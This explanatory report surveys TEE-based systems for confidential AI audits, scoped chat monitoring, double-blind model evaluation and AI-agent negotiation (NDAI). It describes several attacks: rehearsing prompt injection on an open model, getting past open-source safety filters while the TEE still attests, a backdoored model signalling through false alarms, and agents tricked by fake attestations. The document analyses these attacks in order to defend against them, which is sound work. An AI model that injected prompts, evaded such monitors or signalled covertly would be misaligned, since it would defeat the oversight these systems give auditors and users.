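| Exact re-runs of a language model | A proof of concept with a 4-billion-parameter model | An efficient version |
| The isolated room | A design | Construction, attack tests and a fault budget |

The nuclear experience is a reason to be cautious about the estimate of a few years. The Apple IIe barrier only has to compare 12 pairs of numbers, yet no device of this kind has won acceptance from both sides. Cankaya's room would have to run large AI models and programs that change over time. Its main advantage is that each side can rely on its own computer, but both would still have to trust the wiring, the enclosure and the people guarding the room.

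## What has been built, and what must the parties agree on first?

Cankaya's isolated room is still a design, but several simpler systems already run on rented hardware. In Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the software fixes the form of every answer in advance. Auditor-in-a-Box, an open-source prototype from the same year, lets the two parties write the whole procedure themselves and sign it before either hands over any data.

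### One run of Auditor-in-a-Box

The worked example has a user, Alice, and an invented AI company called OpenBrain. The company may learn only what share of Alice's chats are about work. A run goes as follows:

1. The parties agree on a plan that lists every step in order. A step is either a short Python program or a request to a named open-weight model, with rules the model must follow. Both parties sign the exact text.
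2. Each party uses attestation to confirm that the TEE is running the published software, then encrypts its input with the TEE's public key. Alice sends her chats, and OpenBrain sends the prompt it wants to use to sort them.
3. A model (Gemma 4 31B in the example) checks OpenBrain's prompt against the agreed monitoring policy. If the prompt asks for anything else, the run stops there.
4. The model uses the approved prompt to label the chats as work or personal.
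5. A fixed program searches the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three. A further step checks the result against the policy.
6. If the result passes, the TEE releases the totals to OpenBrain.

Suppose Alice uploads 100 chats and neither total may be below three. There are then 95 possible pairs of totals, and a refusal is a 96th possible result, so one run can reveal at most log₂ 96, or about 6.6 bits. If OpenBrain gets a misleading prompt past the check in step 3, those bits might describe something other than work, but the limit still holds provided the fixed program lets nothing through except the two totals.

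A minimum group size usually stops anyone from tracing a statistic to one person, but it protects Alice less because all these chats are hers. It also doesn't stop OpenBrain from isolating a single chat by subtraction. If OpenBrain runs the plan on 100 chats and then on the same 100 plus one more, the change in the totals shows how the model labelled the extra chat, so the parties still need a query budget.

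The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, but its developers say the demo doesn't protect user data. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see what each has submitted. A restart may erase the plans and data. No determined adversary has tried to break the system, so how much it would leak under attack is still unknown.

### Monitoring within an agreed scope

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies this protocol to AI companies that monitor their customers' chats. Customers can't tell whether a company's software is only looking for misuse or also sorting them by political views, since only the prompt would differ. Some customers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the company keeps none of their chats. The company can then check only one request at a time, and may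 miss a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking requests.

Under the proposed compromise, the company keeps the chats but encrypts them with a key that only the TEE holds. The TEE never runs a query outside the signed plan, and changing the scope requires new signatures from both sides. Storing the chats creates a new risk for the customer, because anyone who extracted the key through a flaw in the TEE could read all of them.

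Attestation also can't show what the company does outside the TEE. The company could keep a second, readable copy of the chats and run forbidden queries on it, so the developers rely on human inspectors. An evaluator from an independent organisation such as METR would get access to the company's data and part of its code, then turn the most useful questions into signed plans that might release one bit a week. The evaluator would return regularly to look for new questions and check that the plans were still connected to the company's real systems.

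### Agreeing on the plan

Even perfect hardware can only run the plan as written, and the parties may not know what results a prompt will give on data they haven't seen. Alice and OpenBrain might both accept the label "work-related" but disagree about whether it covers a chat on applying for jobs. The developers compare writing a plan to drafting a contract. Their demo includes a tool that shows how often different prompts raise false alarms or miss real cases, but those rates are a reliable guide only if the private data resemble the test data.

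In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran a small pilot in a TEE, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side provided a mock version of its secret data or model in the same format, so that a researcher could write and test the code before both sides approved it.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The task was trivial, with GPT-2 processing five rows of a biology dataset. Two companies that had to agree on a prompt for judging a merger would probably need much longer.

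### Appeals and the public ledger

Suppose the model wrongly reports that a company has broken a rule. The company could clear itself by opening its files, but that would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. The developers reason that if an alarm is false, some piece of evidence must show that it is. They would give the company a fixed period to supply that evidence in one of two ways:

- It can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that set off the alarm, and have the TEE repeat the check.
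- It can propose a second question, such as whether a name that looks like a public figure's is really the name of an internal product.

Both checks run inside the TEE under signed prompts, so the other party sees the outcome but not the evidence. An honest company can clear itself after a false alarm, so the developers would set the model to catch more real violations even if it also raises more false alarms.

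A dishonest company could abuse this process by trying one edit after another until the alarm stopped. To discourage this, the developers propose recording every rejected query and every appeal, successful or not, in a public ledger whose entries nobody can delete. Repeated attempts to fool the model would appear there as a series of failures, whereas an honest company's ledger would show an occasional correction.

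Appeals and ledger entries are themselves outputs, so they can leak information too:

| Output | What it reveals | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an appeal | Whether the evidence cleared the company | 1 bit |
| Answer to a second question | One more fact about the private data | 1 bit if the answer is yes or no |
| Record of a failed attempt | That a query or appeal failed, and possibly when | Depends on the number and timing of attempts |
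| Summary of a successful appeal | The kind of correction, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." | About 83 bits for five tokens of free text |

The summary is the largest leak because it is public free text written by a model that has read the private data. Five tokens of the summary could carry more information than all the verdicts in a 40-question session of Agentic Witnessing, so a fixed list of standard summaries would be safer.

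The ledger also can't record attempts made elsewhere. A company with a copy of the open model can practise in private and file only the appeal that works. And appeals don't correct missed violations, because a company that the model wrongly clears has no reason to appeal, and the auditor doesn't know that anything went wrong.

One reader of the proposal suggested using five models from auditors in five countries and releasing only the majority verdict. This would make it harder for a backdoored model to signal through a false alarm, because at least three models would have to collude.

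### Inputs written to fool an open model

Because the model is open, either party can practise prompt injection on an identical copy. Attestation doesn't prevent this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with safety filters. A developer can study an open-source filter's weaknesses and write prompts that get past it, and the TEE will still produce a valid proof because the filter did run.

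Auditor-in-a-Box suggests listing several interchangeable models in the plan and having the TEE pick one at random for each run. A document from Bob that fools only one of five models will then succeed one time in five. This helps only if the models have different weaknesses.

Each party could also put its own secret filter in front of the model, because Bob can't practise against a filter he has never seen. But Alice's filter would then be unexamined code reading Bob's plan, so the developers would give it read-only access and let it return only a few bits. A filter that reports "clean" or "suspicious" can leak up to 1 additional bit per document.

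Both defences work mainly by making an attack risky, since a party caught attempting one could face a lawsuit. That might deter a company, but a rival state would have less to fear.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Some of the most developed systems perform a narrower task than an AI intermediary would. They run agreed code that tests one party's secret model on the other party's secret questions.

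Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system of this kind to let users confirm that they are talking to a model that has passed an audit:

1. The model's owner may first compress the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the two versions.
2. The owner sends the encrypted model to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and code.
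3. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall result. It signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, questions and code, and publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When a user later sends a prompt to the model in a TEE, the reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model.

A test of 500 questions marked right or wrong has 501 possible scores, so the score carries at most 9 bits. That's far too little to steal a model, even if the auditor's code is written to hide information in the score.

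Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor. They compressed the model to fit, then compared this setup with a graphics processor running the uncompressed version.

| | Processor with TEE | Same number of cores, no TEE | Graphics processor, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
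| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, the TEE version cost 48 times as much as the graphics processor version. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the cost of the ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics processor, which newer TEEs can include.

The parties could also repeat the audit in TEEs from several manufacturers, so that users could rely on whichever one they trusted. But Schnabl and colleagues note that this would make the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any of those TEEs could expose the model and the questions.

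*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a more recent prototype that handles a far larger model. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors in confidential mode. The auditor could study the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. The TEE made this 33% to 38% slower, mainly because the inspection tool sends many separate instructions over an encrypted link. An auditor could learn much more about the model from those calculations than from a score, so Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what the auditor can take out. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for Tinfoil, which supplied the TEE service.

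In August 2026, Google announced a test with real secrets on both sides. The evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the test the first of its kind for a proprietary model of this class.

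This improves on the 2024 pilot, which used only public stand-ins. But the TEEs were in Google's cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust that Google wouldn't attack its own hardware. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data, and plans to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

### What an imperfect guarantee is worth

None of these systems guarantees perfect secrecy, but the parties may still be better off with one than without. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility using a model of an inventor and an investor. The name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement).

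Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with the investor's backing and $4 million without it. The investor won't pay before seeing the details, but an investor who has seen them can use the invention for free and gain the full $10 million. The inventor expects this, reveals nothing, and ends up with $4 million, while the investor gets nothing. A legal agreement helps only if the inventor can later detect and prove a breach.

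With a TEE, each side sends an AI agent to negotiate:

1. The investor gives one agent a budget, and the inventor gives the other the invention.
2. The agents examine the invention and bargain inside the TEE.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the TEE deletes everything.

If the agents split the extra $6 million equally, the inventor gets $7 million and the investor $3 million. In general, an inventor who alone could earn a fraction α of the value gets a share of (1 + α)/2.

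A zero-knowledge proof could show that the invention has certain properties without revealing it, but the investor would have to know which properties to ask about. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the product is an elephant. An agent that can examine the whole product avoids this problem.

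TEEs can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several TEEs from different providers, any k of which could reconstruct it together. If each of the k providers has a separate chance p of getting caught and would then pay a penalty C, stealing the secret doesn't pay as long as its value is at most

Φ = kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

An earlier line in the derivation uses a different probability of detection, apparently by mistake. With three providers, a 10% chance of catching each and a penalty of $10 million, Φ is about $11.2 million, just enough to protect the invention. With a 1% chance, Φ falls to about $0.9 million. KU Leuven's researchers reported that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. For such an attack, p is close to zero and so is Φ. An inventor whose idea is worth more than Φ can reveal part of it, which may still be better than revealing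 nothing.

The agents can also make mistakes. If the investor's agent offers too little, the inventor's agent rejects the offer and they lose only the deal. If it offers too much, the budget limits the overpayment. In one example, the most valuable possible invention is worth 1 and the inventor's share is 60%. The investor stops making a profit on average when errors reach 0.4 without a budget limit, or 0.6 with one.

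These calculations assume random errors, but an inventor could write a description that manipulates the investor's agent into paying as much as possible every time. The budget would still cap the investor's loss on one deal. But neither safeguard limits how much information gets out, so after a failed negotiation the TEE should release only "no deal".

### Agents that can forget

The NDAI arrangement relies on the ability to examine an idea and then forget it, which people don't have. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, explore this ability with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that the person has taken it. With such a pill, a buyer could pay for information, inspect it, and get a refund after forgetting it.

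Forgetting can also profit the person who forgets. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a product to the same customer on two days. The most the customer will pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a purchase shows that the customer will pay a higher price, and the customer, anticipating this, is more reluctant to buy. In equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges 0.30 on the first day, then 0.60 if the customer bought and 0.30 otherwise, and earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who is certain to forget charges 0.50 on both days and earns 0.50 on average.

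Being able to forget doesn't necessarily make a deal better for both sides. Under the same assumptions, the customer's average benefit falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a loss larger than the shopkeeper's gain.

Forgetting changes other people's behaviour only if they believe it has happened. A computer can keep a hidden copy of the information, so Schlegel and Sun suggest using a TEE to enforce deletion.

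### Do agents behave differently in a TEE?

In theory, the inventor's agent should reveal everything inside a secure TEE and nothing outside one. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this. They gave ten models the role of the inventor's agent and had a buyer's agent ask for the technical details of ten inventions. They ran each pairing of model and invention five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no secret details disclosed) to 1 (all of them disclosed).

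| Model | Told there was no TEE | Told it was in a TEE | Told, and attestation passed | Told, but attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |

Telling the ten models that they were in a TEE, without an attestation, raised disclosure by 47% on average. A passing attestation added little to the average because seven models disclosed more but three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 71%. After a failed attestation, all ten were more cautious than when they had only been told they were in a TEE.

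No model actually ran in a TEE, and the attestation results were fake. The test covered only a single reply, and the prompt explained the theory behind NDAI, so the test doesn't show how agents would act in a long negotiation. In an earlier experiment by the same team, AI players of the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI rules. Bottazzi and Park suspect the players didn't recognise that they were in a protected setting.

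An agent that is too cautious in a real TEE may lose the inventor a deal, but if it accepts a false claim that it is running in a TEE, it can give away the secret. GPT-5.2 disclosed about 44% of the details even after a failed attestation, so the inventor shouldn't leave the decision to disclose to the agent. Ordinary software can check the attestation first and give the agent the invention only if the check passes.
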